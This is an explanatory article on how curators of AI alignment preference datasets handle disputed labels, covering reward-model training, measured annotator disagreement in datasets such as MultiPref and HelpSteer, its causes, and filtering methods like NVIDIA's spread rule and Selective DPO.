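# Dropping, relabeling or keeping disputed items in alignment datasets

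## What a disputed item is and what can be done with it

Developers test AI assistants, and partly train them, on alignment datasets, which are collections of judgments about answers. For each entry, a person or model picks the better of two answers to the same question or labels a single answer as helpful, harmful or correct. The people and models often disagree, and an entry whose label they disagree on is called a disputed item. A curator can delete a disputed item, change its label, record the disagreement or leave the entry alone, and each choice affects what a model learns.

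### From a comparison to a trained model

The most common entry is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the better response. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI developer Anthropic collected such pairs for a dataset now known as HH-RLHF. Crowd workers chatted with a language model about any text-based task. At each turn they saw two possible responses and picked the more helpful and honest one to continue with. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful response.

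Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI had about 40 contractors rank four to nine responses to each prompt in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). This was faster because a ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four responses give six pairs and nine give 36. In other datasets, a judge model supplies the labels.

Annotators usually express more than a bare choice, but much of what they thought about close calls is lost before training starts. Some interfaces offer them a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, while others use an eight-point scale that requires them to favor one response. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course on post-training that almost everyone then reduces the answers to "chosen" and "rejected". Bai and colleagues also left out ties and any comparison in which the worker expressed only the weakest available preference.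 Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diverging Preferences* that the standard practice is to keep the majority label when several annotators judge the same pair.

The next step is to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. The link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

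Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The probability that A wins depends only on the reward gap, r_A − r_B. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Equivalently, the gap is the logarithm of the odds that A wins, as Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) write it in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*.

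Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which means minimizing this loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The push that a pair exerts on the gap equals 1 − σ(gap), or 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second. A label that contradicts the reward model therefore pushes about seven times as hard as one that fits it, which helps if the label is right but does harm if it is wrong. The loss on a single pair also keeps falling as the gap widens, and the formula does not take into account how many annotators dissented.

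The scores then stand in for the annotators. In the procedure of Ouyang and colleagues, the language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity it maximizes is, in its basic form,

r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability it gave before this stage began. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, with β setting its size, and it limits how far the language model can exploit quirks in the scores. The prompts at this stage need no human labels, so an error that the reward model picked up from a disputed pair can spread to answers that no annotator ever saw. Direct preference optimization (DPO) omits the separate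 reward model and trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

### Who disagrees with whom

In the simplest kind of dispute, annotators disagree with each other. MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judge each pair of responses, contains a prompt asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response lists factors to consider in 356 words, while the other says in 53 words that the choice depends on personal preference. Zhang and colleagues give this as an example of diverging preferences, in which annotators make opposing judgments and may each have good reason to. Here the annotators disagreed about how long an answer should be.

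A model can also contradict the recorded label. Bai and colleagues report a pair in which a user asks how the US presidential election works. The response labeled better admits to not knowing and suggests a Google search. The other is a fluent but flawed account of the Electoral College, which gives the total number of electors as 270 instead of 538. The label was right, but their reward models strongly favored the fluent account. Researchers wrote that pair by hand for an evaluation set. The same conflict appears when a curator runs a model over training data, but there the annotator may be wrong. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) used a judge model to audit the training part of HH-RLHF and found pairs in which the annotator had chosen a harmful instruction over a safe refusal.

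Finally, a person or a model can dispute a gold label, the label treated as correct for checking other labels or grading models. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, show a test item about business etiquette in Japan. The response with the gold label contains the claim that women there customarily take the lead in business meetings. The other response covers hierarchy, formal titles and punctuality, and a model that picks it loses a point.

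Gold labels deserve separate treatment because each one alone determines whether a model passed an item, while random errors partly cancel out across the many thousands of labels in a training set. Land and Bikel make the same distinction for pairs with no single best answer, which they consider usable for training but poorly suited to a benchmark.

The disputes a curator can see depend on what the dataset's creators kept. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, looked for datasets in which two different groups of annotators had judged the same items, and found that two of the four candidates could not be used for this comparison. PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation, and NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 came with combined scores and no annotator identities. Zhang and colleagues could study disagreement in HelpSteer2 only because its creators helped them release the individual annotations. If a dataset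 has a single label per pair, it contains no record of disagreement among annotators, and a curator needs a model or a new human check to find doubtful labels.

### How common disputes are

Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in about 39% of the roughly 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of the 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2. They counted pairs where annotators disagreed on which response was better, except those where every annotator reported a tie or only a slight preference. Annotators significantly preferred opposite responses in 11% of the MultiPref pairs and 15% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators score each response from 1 to 5. Its figures include pairs that were excluded from the original public release because of high disagreement, so that release lacks many of the disputed pairs.

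The same study reports a weighted kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the maximum possible, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The weighted version counts strong preferences in opposite directions as a larger disagreement than a one-step difference on the scale.

Kappa can be much lower than the raw percentage of agreement. In *AttuneBench* (2026), a benchmark of emotional intelligence in language models, two annotators picked the same winner 61.2% of the time, which gives a kappa of only 0.21. Another two agreed on 49.1% of pairs, for a kappa of −0.02. When nearly every item has the same label, kappa can be close to zero even if annotators almost always agree. Two annotators for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when an assistant should use remembered preferences, accepted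 397 and 394 of 400 test situations. They agreed on 97.75% of them, but the agreement expected by chance was 97.77%, so kappa was −0.010. They had rejected entirely different situations. High agreement on the easy majority of items is no evidence that annotators agree on the exceptions, which are often what a curator cares about.

The disagreement in recent datasets is not new. Older projects reported it as raw agreement. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI project, reported that labelers agreed with each other about 72% to 73% of the time. Researchers on the project, who did not discuss the comparisons first, agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest ones and 80% on the easiest. Ouyang and colleagues found 72.6% agreement among the labelers who produced their training data. Bai and colleagues, who did not filter workers by agreement, found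 only about 63% between Anthropic researchers and crowd workers. If each response wins half the time, chance agreement is 50%, so 73% corresponds to an unweighted kappa of about 0.46 and 63% to about 0.26.

Whether a pair looks disputed also depends on who annotates it. In MultiPref, two crowd workers and two screened experts annotate each pair. According to Jha, the two experts disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time. On 2,885 pairs, the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowd workers, but Jha found that the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these. A pair can therefore look settled merely because its annotators came from the same pool. Jha regards 9.2% as a lower bound, since these are the easier pairs. Across the whole dataset, the figure ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how one breaks ties within each group.

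Models disagree with recorded labels about as often as people do. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) scored five open DPO datasets with an independent reward model. In four of them, the chosen response got the higher score in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The fifth had fewer conflicts; it contains only code, where faults are easier to spot. On the test part of HH-RLHF, Song and colleagues found that three models each disagreed with the human label about 37% of the time. Anthropic's researchers had disagreed with the crowd workers roughly as often in 2022, so the 37% should not be attributed entirely to model error or entirely to label error.

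Doubtful gold labels are rarer overall. Land and Bikel collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks and flagged the items on which stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to disagree with the gold label. There were 874 of these, about 5% of the items they could analyze. A judge model classified 81% of the flagged items as mislabeled or subjective, against 3% of the rest. The judge is not fully independent, though, because it is also a strong model and may make the same mistakes as the others. The share of items flagged was under 1% in a set of grade-school math problems but 32% in the hard chat portion of RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models.

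### One pair, five annotators

Suppose five annotators judge one preference pair, and three choose response A while two choose response B. The usual practice is to record only the majority label, A, which makes the pair look exactly like one on which all five agreed. A curator who wants to avoid this has six other options.

- Dropping deletes the pair, so that none of the five votes affects training.
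- Flipping reverses the recorded label and makes B the chosen response, typically because one or more models score B well above A.
- Adjudicating sends the pair to further annotators, a discussion or an expert, whose decision replaces the vote.
- Soft labeling records a probability of 0.6 for A in place of a flat win, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) does for datasets with several annotations per pair.
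- Discounting keeps A as the label but gives the pair, or the votes of annotators whom the curator considers unreliable, less weight in the loss.
- Representing the disagreement means training a reward model on all five votes so that it can predict a split, for example by giving each response a range of scores.

A soft label of 0.6 requires the vote count, which many datasets no longer have, but a curator can drop or flip a pair with only one label and a model that contradicts it. Flipping makes sense only if the two annotators who chose B were right and the other three were wrong. Adjudication is useful only if further review can settle the disagreement, which is plausible if someone overlooked a factual error but much less so if two people simply like shorter answers.

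## Why annotators disagree, and how the causes are told apart

Whether to drop, relabel or keep a disputed pair depends on why the annotators disagreed, which the vote count alone doesn't show. For example, three annotators might choose response A and two choose response B. If the two overlooked a factual error in B, deleting their votes loses little. If they chose B because they like shorter answers, deleting their votes removes accurate information about what people want. They may also have had no opinion and picked B because the form required a choice.

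### Ten causes in two datasets

Zhang and colleagues randomly drew 100 pairs with diverging preferences from each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and identified ten causes of disagreement in four classes. The percentages below are the share of diverging pairs in which they saw each cause.

| Class | Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | Told to pretend to be a database server, one response describes the software and the other acts as a command line | 20% | 22% |
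| Style | Verbosity | 356 words or 53 words on gold and silver necklaces | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | Two regional hot pots, compared in a numbered list or under headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the manner of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | Schrödinger's cat, with or without the Copenhagen interpretation | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | Physical discipline for pets: an objection or a list of methods | 16% | 0% |
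| Refusals | Capabilities | A garbled sum: "not possible to evaluate" or an attempt at it | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply or refuse | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two ways to refuse | A loaded question about Latinos: a general reflection or a direct correction | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in a response | A number theory question, answered with a method for finding primes | 14% | 24% |

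Each column adds up to about 160% because a pair can have several causes. Verbosity is the most common in both datasets. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes and that annotator mistakes explain far fewer. But the mix of causes depends heavily on the prompts. Disputes over safety and over how to refuse are frequent in MultiPref and absent from the HelpSteer2 figures, so a curator should not apply these percentages to another dataset.

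The last row counts pairs in which a response contains a mistake, which is not the same as the rate of label noise. An annotator who overlooked the mistake probably gave a wrong label, but one who noticed it may still have found the response better overall. The other rows can also include wrong labels, since a careless annotator can misjudge two responses that differ mainly in length.

To test the scheme, three authors coded the same 50 new pairs from each dataset. When only identical sets of causes counted as agreement, their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. With partial credit for overlapping sets, Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, was 0.68 and 0.62. This is moderate agreement. With so few pairs, a figure such as 14% could easily be off by six or seven points.

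A bigger weakness is that the authors inferred the causes from the texts without asking the annotators. When one answer is almost seven times as long as the other, length is a plausible reason for a split vote, but an annotator may have had a different reason or none. The taxonomy therefore lists what people could reasonably have disagreed about in each pair.

### Ratings without a preference behind them

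Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers rarely check whether an annotator has a preference at all. They draw on decades of survey research. In 1964 Philip Converse compared the same people's answers to the same political questions at different times and found low correlations on several issues. Psychologists later showed that people often form a preference only when someone asks. For example, people choose differently when they are told of a "90% survival rate" than when they are told of a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing.

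Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four categories and propose a treatment for each. Their main examples come from PRISM, in which participants score a chatbot's responses on a 100-point scale.

- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view on the matter. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The proposed treatment is to exclude such ratings or give them less weight.
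- A constructed preference is one that the annotator puts together on the spot from whatever stands out. A chatbot declined to say whether Kanye West is a good role model, and one participant scored that reply 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. Here curators should ask better questions, for instance by collecting separate ratings for separate qualities, and interpret existing ratings with caution.
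- A measurement artifact comes from a failure in the rating process. One participant gave scores of 47 and 1 to a response that merely repeated the prompt, and had probably not read it carefully the time it got 47. The remedy is to repair the task or screen the annotators.
- A genuine preference reflects the annotator's values or tastes, even if it is not fully settled. Developers should train on it and, where people differ, use methods that represent the difference.

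### How often annotators contradict themselves

To estimate how common unstable ratings are, Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets for very similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where 100 annotators rate how harmful a request is, 240 of 673 pairs (35.7%) were.

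Both figures probably overstate how often people contradict themselves. PluriHarms contains no exact repeats. Its 673 observations come from only seven pairs of similar requests, and four of these pairs differ in ways that should affect the rating, such as how graphic a description of animal cruelty the user wants. On the three pairs the researchers considered equivalent, 29.2% of annotators' ratings differed by more than 15 points and 16.7% by more than 30. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses. In the rest, participants may have scored different answers differently. An appendix gives a much higher rate for PRISM, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs at the same thresholds, and the researchers do not explain why it differs from the 19.9%.

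The cleanest evidence comes from 44 cases in which the prompt, response and chatbot were identical. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the cases (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

The 57% covers only 44 cases that the researchers selected because the scores had moved. They do not report how many identical repeats stayed stable, so the figure does not show what share of all ratings lack a preference. They also considered the subject of the exchange when classifying cases, reasoning that nobody has a real preference about a greeting. Their finding that all 18 cases of small talk were non-attitudes is therefore largely a result of the coding method. Only four cases involved contested values, and none of those was a non-attitude,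 so the set offers little evidence about the value judgments that worry Ghafouri and colleagues most. Scoring is also a different task from comparing. Someone with no idea where a greeting belongs on a 100-point scale may still reliably prefer a polite one to a rude one.

A repeat test that did not select for inconsistency is a better guide to preference pairs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants rejudged 75 pairs of chatbot responses after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better, although a gap of that size could be chance in so small a sample. Some of the mismatches involved an answer of "about the same" rather than a reversal.

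People are much more consistent on some other tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and every repeat rating fell within one point of the original. However, judging similarity leaves less room for taste than judging which response is better.

### Why votes alone cannot reveal the cause

When an item has only one vote, the label alone doesn't show whether the annotator had a firm preference, misread the question or guessed. If a model predicts a different label, that shows only that the label is unusual given what the model has learned.

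More votes do not solve the problem if they are anonymous and the form forces a choice. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove this for a simple model of annotation. Count a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1, and let m be the average answer that one annotator would give after judging the same pair many times. Three quantities then describe the pair:

- μ is the average of m across annotators, or the overall lean toward A.
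- τ is the variance of m across annotators, which measures lasting disagreement between people.
- α is the share of judgments in which the annotator has no strict preference, for example because the responses seem tied.

If annotators without a preference choose at random, then

P(vote for A) = (1 + μ)/2

Neither τ nor α appears in the formula, so they can't be determined from any number of anonymous votes unless the vote is unanimous. An even split means μ = 0. It could come from annotators who each waver between A and B (τ = 0, α = 0), from two firm camps of equal size (τ = 1, α = 0), or from people who see a tie and have to pick something (τ = 0, α = 1).

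Asking the same person twice separates the camps from the waverers. Two different annotators disagree with probability (1 − μ²)/2. One annotator gives two different answers with probability (1 − μ² − τ)/2. Subtracting the second from the first gives

disagreement between people − disagreement with oneself = τ/2

If different annotators disagree on 40% of judgments and individual annotators contradict themselves on 30%, the 10-point gap means that a quarter of the disagreement between people is lasting. Letting annotators abstain or declare a tie reveals α directly. Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting more information where α is high, personalizing the model where τ is high, and treating the disagreement as noise where both are low.

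This requires far more data than alignment datasets usually contain. Saravanan and colleagues' simulations used 512 anonymous votes per pair, plus up to 64 repeats and 64 votes with an option to abstain, while MultiPref has four votes per pair. A curator could realistically estimate τ only for a whole type of pair, such as all pairs that differ mainly in length.

The formula also assumes that annotators judge the pair afresh each time. If they remember their first answer, they will look too consistent and τ will come out too high. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress could also shift annotators' judgments. The shift might be in the same direction for everyone who works under the same conditions, in which case averaging would not remove it. The paper proposes tests for this but has no results yet.

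### What each check detects and misses

Repeating items is the cheapest way to check whether annotators are consistent with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing annotators 5% to 8% of their items twice, with at least 20 other items in between. At 50 cents per label, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Someone who guesses between two responses will match their earlier choice about half the time, so self-agreement near 50% is a warning sign. It does not show whether the person had no opinion, changed focus or read carelessly. Ghafouri and colleagues consider 15 to 20 repeats per annotator sufficient, but this gives only a rough estimate for each person. Someone who matches on 14 of 20 could have a true self-agreement rate from about 50% to 85%.

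Rewording an item tests whether a judgment depends on phrasing. Ghafouri and colleagues take such dependence as a sign of a constructed preference. One PluriHarms annotator gave a harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to much the same request in different words. The two versions averaged 79.6 and 64.7 across all annotators, and adding more annotators does not remove a shift that they share.

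It is hard to reword a question without changing what it asks. For example, changing "accurate" to "accurate and complete" adds a criterion. If different people see the two versions, differences between the people can also look like effects of the wording. Rewording may have only a modest effect when the task is clear. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), ten experienced freelancers rated 650 items under paraphrased instructions. Their kappa was 0.80, and paraphrasing changed it by 0.07.

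Swapping the order of two responses catches annotators who favor a position or stop reading once they find an acceptable answer. It misses habits unrelated to position, such as always picking the longer response. Choosing the first response more often does not prove position bias. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 annotators compared pairs from Anthropic's data and chose the first response 43% of the time and the second 37%. The same annotators gave the first responses slightly higher scores when they rated each response separately, which suggests that those responses were better.

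None of these checks catches annotators who interpret a criterion differently from one another but consistently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another emotionally supportive. Both will give the same answers a week later, so their dispute will look like a difference in values even though clearer instructions might resolve it. Differential item functioning analysis, a method from educational testing, identifies items that people from different groups rate differently even though their ratings are otherwise similar. It requires background information on the annotators and several items per criterion, and it misses interpretations that vary within a group. Interviews can reveal these, but Ghafouri and colleagues suggest only 10 to 20 interviews, and only for projects with a large budget.

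Another approach is to ask annotators for their reasons and let them reconsider. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) did this for 500 items that ask whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators explained each of their labels. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it no longer accepted their own explanation. The aim was to separate errors from human label variation, a term *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) introduced for plausible differences that arise from ambiguity, uncertainty, genuine disagreement or several correct answers.

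The annotators identified errors of their own in 37.6% of the items. This is not a typical error rate, because Weber-Genzel and colleagues chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Removing the explanations that their own writers rejected raised agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.35 to 0.50, but many items still had more than one valid label. Errors and legitimate variation therefore occurred together, often on the same item. The method can also produce odd judgments. One sentence said that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and an annotator decided that this contradicted a price of $5. That annotator later rejected their own explanation, while two colleagues accepted it. The work took about 41 hours per annotator, so it suits a small sample better than a whole training set.

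The set of disputed items can change with the annotation format. Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators judged the same 720 pairs in two formats, comparing the two responses and scoring each one separately. The items with large disagreements in one format were mostly different from those in the other, with an overlap of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The annotators' own preferences matched exactly across the two formats only 60% of the time. Some of this instability is chance, because each item had only two annotators, but a curator who drops every disputed pair may still be deleting pairs that annotators would have agreed on in a different format.

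### Whether the two accounts conflict

Zhang and colleagues attribute most disagreement to real differences between people, while Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that many ratings express a preference at all. Much of the apparent conflict arises because they used different data. Zhang and colleagues studied how different people compared two responses. They left out pairs on which every annotator reported a tie or a slight preference, and so excluded many of the cases where indecision is most likely. Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's repeated scores for single items, and closely examined only the cases in which the scores had changed. Eighteen of their 44 cases were greetings, thanks and similar small talk, whereas the examples in Zhang and colleagues' taxonomy are requests for information, advice or writing.

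The two accounts also overlap. If two annotators disagree about whether a cautious reply is balanced or evasive, Zhang and colleagues would file the pair under refusals. Ghafouri and colleagues call it a constructed preference when a single annotator moves between those views. They accept that someone who picks response A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a developer can reasonably train on, and that people probably have stable preferences where one response is clearly better.

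Researchers still disagree about how to treat a split vote on a pair that no annotator has judged twice. Zhang and colleagues used existing annotations with no repeat judgments, so they cannot show that the people who chose the 53-word necklace answer would choose it again. Asking the same annotators to judge MultiPref's diverging pairs again would do much to settle the question. Without such a test, the causes in the taxonomy are plausible explanations, and the share of disagreement that would persist is unknown.

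Policies for disputed items differ in how much they assume about the cause of the disagreement. A soft label records only the share of votes, which is all that anonymous votes show. Flipping a label assumes that it is an error, and using a separate reward model for each group of users assumes that the groups' preferences last. Removing inconsistent annotators assumes that their ratings contain little information, and it can change the majority label on some items. The last three policies require evidence beyond the vote count, such as a factual mistake that a reviewer can confirm or repeat judgments on a sample of similar pairs.

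## Dropping disputed pairs

A curator can drop a disputed pair without deciding which annotators were right. The curator only has to assume that the pair would do more harm than good in training, either because its label may be wrong or because the annotators had no firm preference. Dropping is also simple, and several datasets were filtered this way before release. But curators define disputes differently, and small details of a rule can determine whether a disputed pair is removed or kept as if the annotators had all agreed.

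### How NVIDIA filters its datasets

The chip maker NVIDIA has used similar filters in three datasets. For HelpSteer2, annotators rated each response separately for helpfulness and four other qualities on a five-point scale. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, describe these steps:

1. Three annotators rate a response. If their helpfulness ratings differ by more than 2 points, two more annotators rate it.
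2. The researchers keep the three annotations that agree most.
3. People at the annotation company review every annotation at least twice. The company removes the work of annotators whom it does not trust or who often disagree with others.
4. The researchers delete a prompt and both its responses if the remaining helpfulness ratings of either response still differ by more than 2 points.

The last step removed about 10% of the samples and left 10,681 prompts with two responses each. The company and the researchers excluded about half of all annotations in total. On average, 3.41 people annotated each sample. If that figure counts every annotator, steps 2 and 4 removed only about a fifth of the annotations, and quality checks removed most of the others that were excluded. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that annotators can differ because of individual preferences as well as misunderstandings.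 They chose the 2-point threshold to balance keeping data with reducing noise.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added direct comparisons of the same responses. Three to five annotators rated most pairs on a scale from −3 (response 1 is much better) to +3 (response 2 is much better), with no zero. The researchers kept the three closest ratings for each pair and dropped the pair if these still differed by more than 2. Otherwise, they averaged the three ratings and rounded to the nearest whole number. They also dropped pairs that rounded to 0, since a near-zero average indicates little confidence in either response.

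The spread rule removed 10% of the pairs. Of those that remained, 22% averaged to 0 and were dropped as ties, which left 7,118 pairs. The original set therefore had about 10,100 pairs, of which the researchers dropped roughly 1,000 for a large spread and 2,000 as ties. Together, the two rules removed about 30% of the data, mostly ties.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied the same rule to a larger dataset in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. The dataset has 40,476 pairs after filtering and covers general questions, science, code and 13 languages besides English. They also removed any pair if even one annotator had marked both responses as invalid. They kept ties in the public release but did not train their reward models on them. The researchers think a large spread suggests that the task was too subjective or that annotators missed something important, and the rule removes the pair in either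 case.

### When dissent deletes a pair and when it vanishes

The HelpSteer3 rule can produce very different results from similar votes:

| Ratings | Three closest | Spread | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2, +2, +1, −2, −2 | +2, +2, +1 | 1 | Label of +2: response 2 is better |
| +2, +1, −1 | +2, +1, −1 | 3 | Deleted |
| +1, +1, −1 | +1, +1, −1 | 2 | Tie: released, but not used to train the reward model |
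| −3, −1, +2, +3 | −1, +2, +3 | 4 | Deleted |

In the first row, two of five annotators (40%) clearly preferred response 1, but the label is as confident as it would be without their votes. In the second row, one of three annotators (33%) slightly preferred response 1, and that was enough to drop the pair.

This follows from the scale. If a pair has only three ratings, any dissent keeps it out of reward model training, because ratings on opposite sides of zero differ by more than 2 unless they are −1 and +1, and a mix of those always averages to a tie. With five valid ratings, at least three are on the same side of zero and so differ by at most 2. The spread rule therefore cannot delete the pair, however sharply people disagree about it. Collecting more ratings makes a contested pair more likely to be kept, usually without the dissenting ratings.

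The filter also makes agreement figures hard to interpret. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the weighted kappa of the raw ratings was 0.489. It rose to 0.843 after the researchers removed outlying ratings and pairs with a large spread, and to 0.878 after they removed ties. But a filter that selects for agreement will raise kappa even if the ratings are meaningless. Suppose three annotators choose at random among the six ratings and a curator deletes every pair with a spread above 2. The surviving pairs would have a weighted kappa of about 0.83. Only 28% of pairs would survive, compared with 90% in HelpSteer2-Preference, where extra annotators made some pairs more likely to survive. The raw kappa and the share of surviving pairs are better evidence of real agreement than the final kappa.

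Wang and colleagues report that a 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on the filtered HelpSteer2 data scored 88.8% on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score. The same model trained on HH-RLHF scored 73.9%. This comparison does not isolate the filter's effect, because the two datasets also differ in their prompts, responses, annotators and rating scales.

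### What developers do with ties

Annotators in the HelpSteer comparisons cannot report a tie, so ties usually come from averaging their ratings. Wang and colleagues left out the option so that annotators would look harder for differences. The HelpSteer3 guidelines also instruct annotators who consider two responses tied to slightly prefer the shorter one, and they reserve "slightly better" for minor differences and matters of personal preference. A rating of +1 can therefore reflect a small difference in quality, personal taste or the length rule. When such ratings in opposite directions average to 0, the pair is dropped from training, which probably removes some disputes over taste.

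The share of pairs that become ties may also depend on who manages the annotators. In HelpSteer3-Preference, ratings for general questions, science and code cluster around −2 and +2, while ratings for other languages cluster around 0. A different company managed the multilingual annotators. Wang and colleagues suggest that the company behind the first three groups may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, although easier prompts could also explain the difference. Leaving out ties therefore removes a larger share of the multilingual pairs.

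*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a tie that annotators agree on from a failure to agree. The researchers built a benchmark for reward models that score text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Three computer science PhD students judged which of two responses better met each item's written criterion, or whether the two were equivalent. The researchers discarded 23% of items because the criterion was too vague or too specific and another 15% because the students reached no consensus, which left 3,725 items. If both percentages refer to the original pool, disagreement removed about 900 of roughly 6,000 items.

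The benchmark keeps ties that the students agreed on as a third answer, which developers can include or leave out. The researchers' own reward model was right on 73.7% of items without ties and 65.4% when ties were included. Part of that drop is inevitable, because a guess among three answers is less likely to be right than a guess between two. The 15% applies to a test set and is not the share of disputed pairs that the researchers removed from their training data, most of which they took from existing datasets.

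### Selective DPO: dropping pairs that are hard to learn

A curator can also filter pairs that have only one label. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, drop those that are hard for a model to learn. Their method, Selective DPO, uses the DPO loss, which is the loss for reward models with a change in log probability in place of the score:

loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_c|x)/π₀(y_c|x)] − β log[π(y_r|x)/π₀(y_r|x)] )

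Here y_c is the chosen response and y_r the rejected one. As before, π is the model in training and π₀ the model before training. The method has three steps:

1. Split the dataset into random halves and train one model on each half with DPO. Repeat this with two more random splits, for six models in all.
2. Compute the loss on each pair with the three models that did not train on it. The average is the pair's validation loss.
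3. Rank the pairs by validation loss and train a new model on those with the lowest loss, from easy to hard.

A loss of 0.69 means that training on other pairs has not moved the model toward either response, and a higher loss means that this training has moved it toward the rejected one. In effect, Selective DPO drops pairs whose labels a model trained on the rest of the dataset does not predict.

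To check that this reflects a stable property of the pairs, Gao and colleagues measured how many training steps models needed to reliably tell the two responses in a pair apart. They tracked 300 held-out pairs in 40 runs with different models and training data, and found that models learned the pairs in a very similar order. A pair's average number of steps and its average validation loss had a rank correlation of about 0.93.

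In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues kept the easiest half of UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs whose responses GPT-4 had rated. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Mistral-7B won 12.5% of comparisons after ordinary DPO and 28.9% after Selective DPO. For Llama-3-8B, the win rate rose from 15.5% to 25.3%. Most of the gain came from leaving out the hard pairs, since presenting the easy pairs in random order worked about as well.

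The best share of data to keep grew with the size of the model. On a smaller dataset of about 7,000 pairs, results peaked at 64% of the data for a model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for one with 7 billion and 81% for one with 14 billion. Gao and colleagues conclude that hard pairs exceed what a small model can learn. If so, a filter designed for small models could discard pairs that would help larger ones. The peaks come from curves fitted to a reward model's scores, and 14 billion parameters is small by current standards, so these results don't give a reliable estimate for today's largest models.

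### Whether the hard pairs are mislabeled

A pair could also be hard to learn because its label is wrong. To test this, Gao and colleagues flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in the smaller dataset. Performance still declined when training reached those pairs, so they concluded that wrong labels were not the main cause. In UltraFeedback, they flipped only the labels that a separate reward model contradicted, which raised the win rate by just 0.6 points for Mistral and 0.4 for Llama.

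The 40% test does not rule out a large number of errors. Flipping a whole group corrects the wrong labels but makes the right ones wrong, so it should help only if more than half of the labels were wrong. If 30% had been wrong, flipping would have raised the error rate to 70%.

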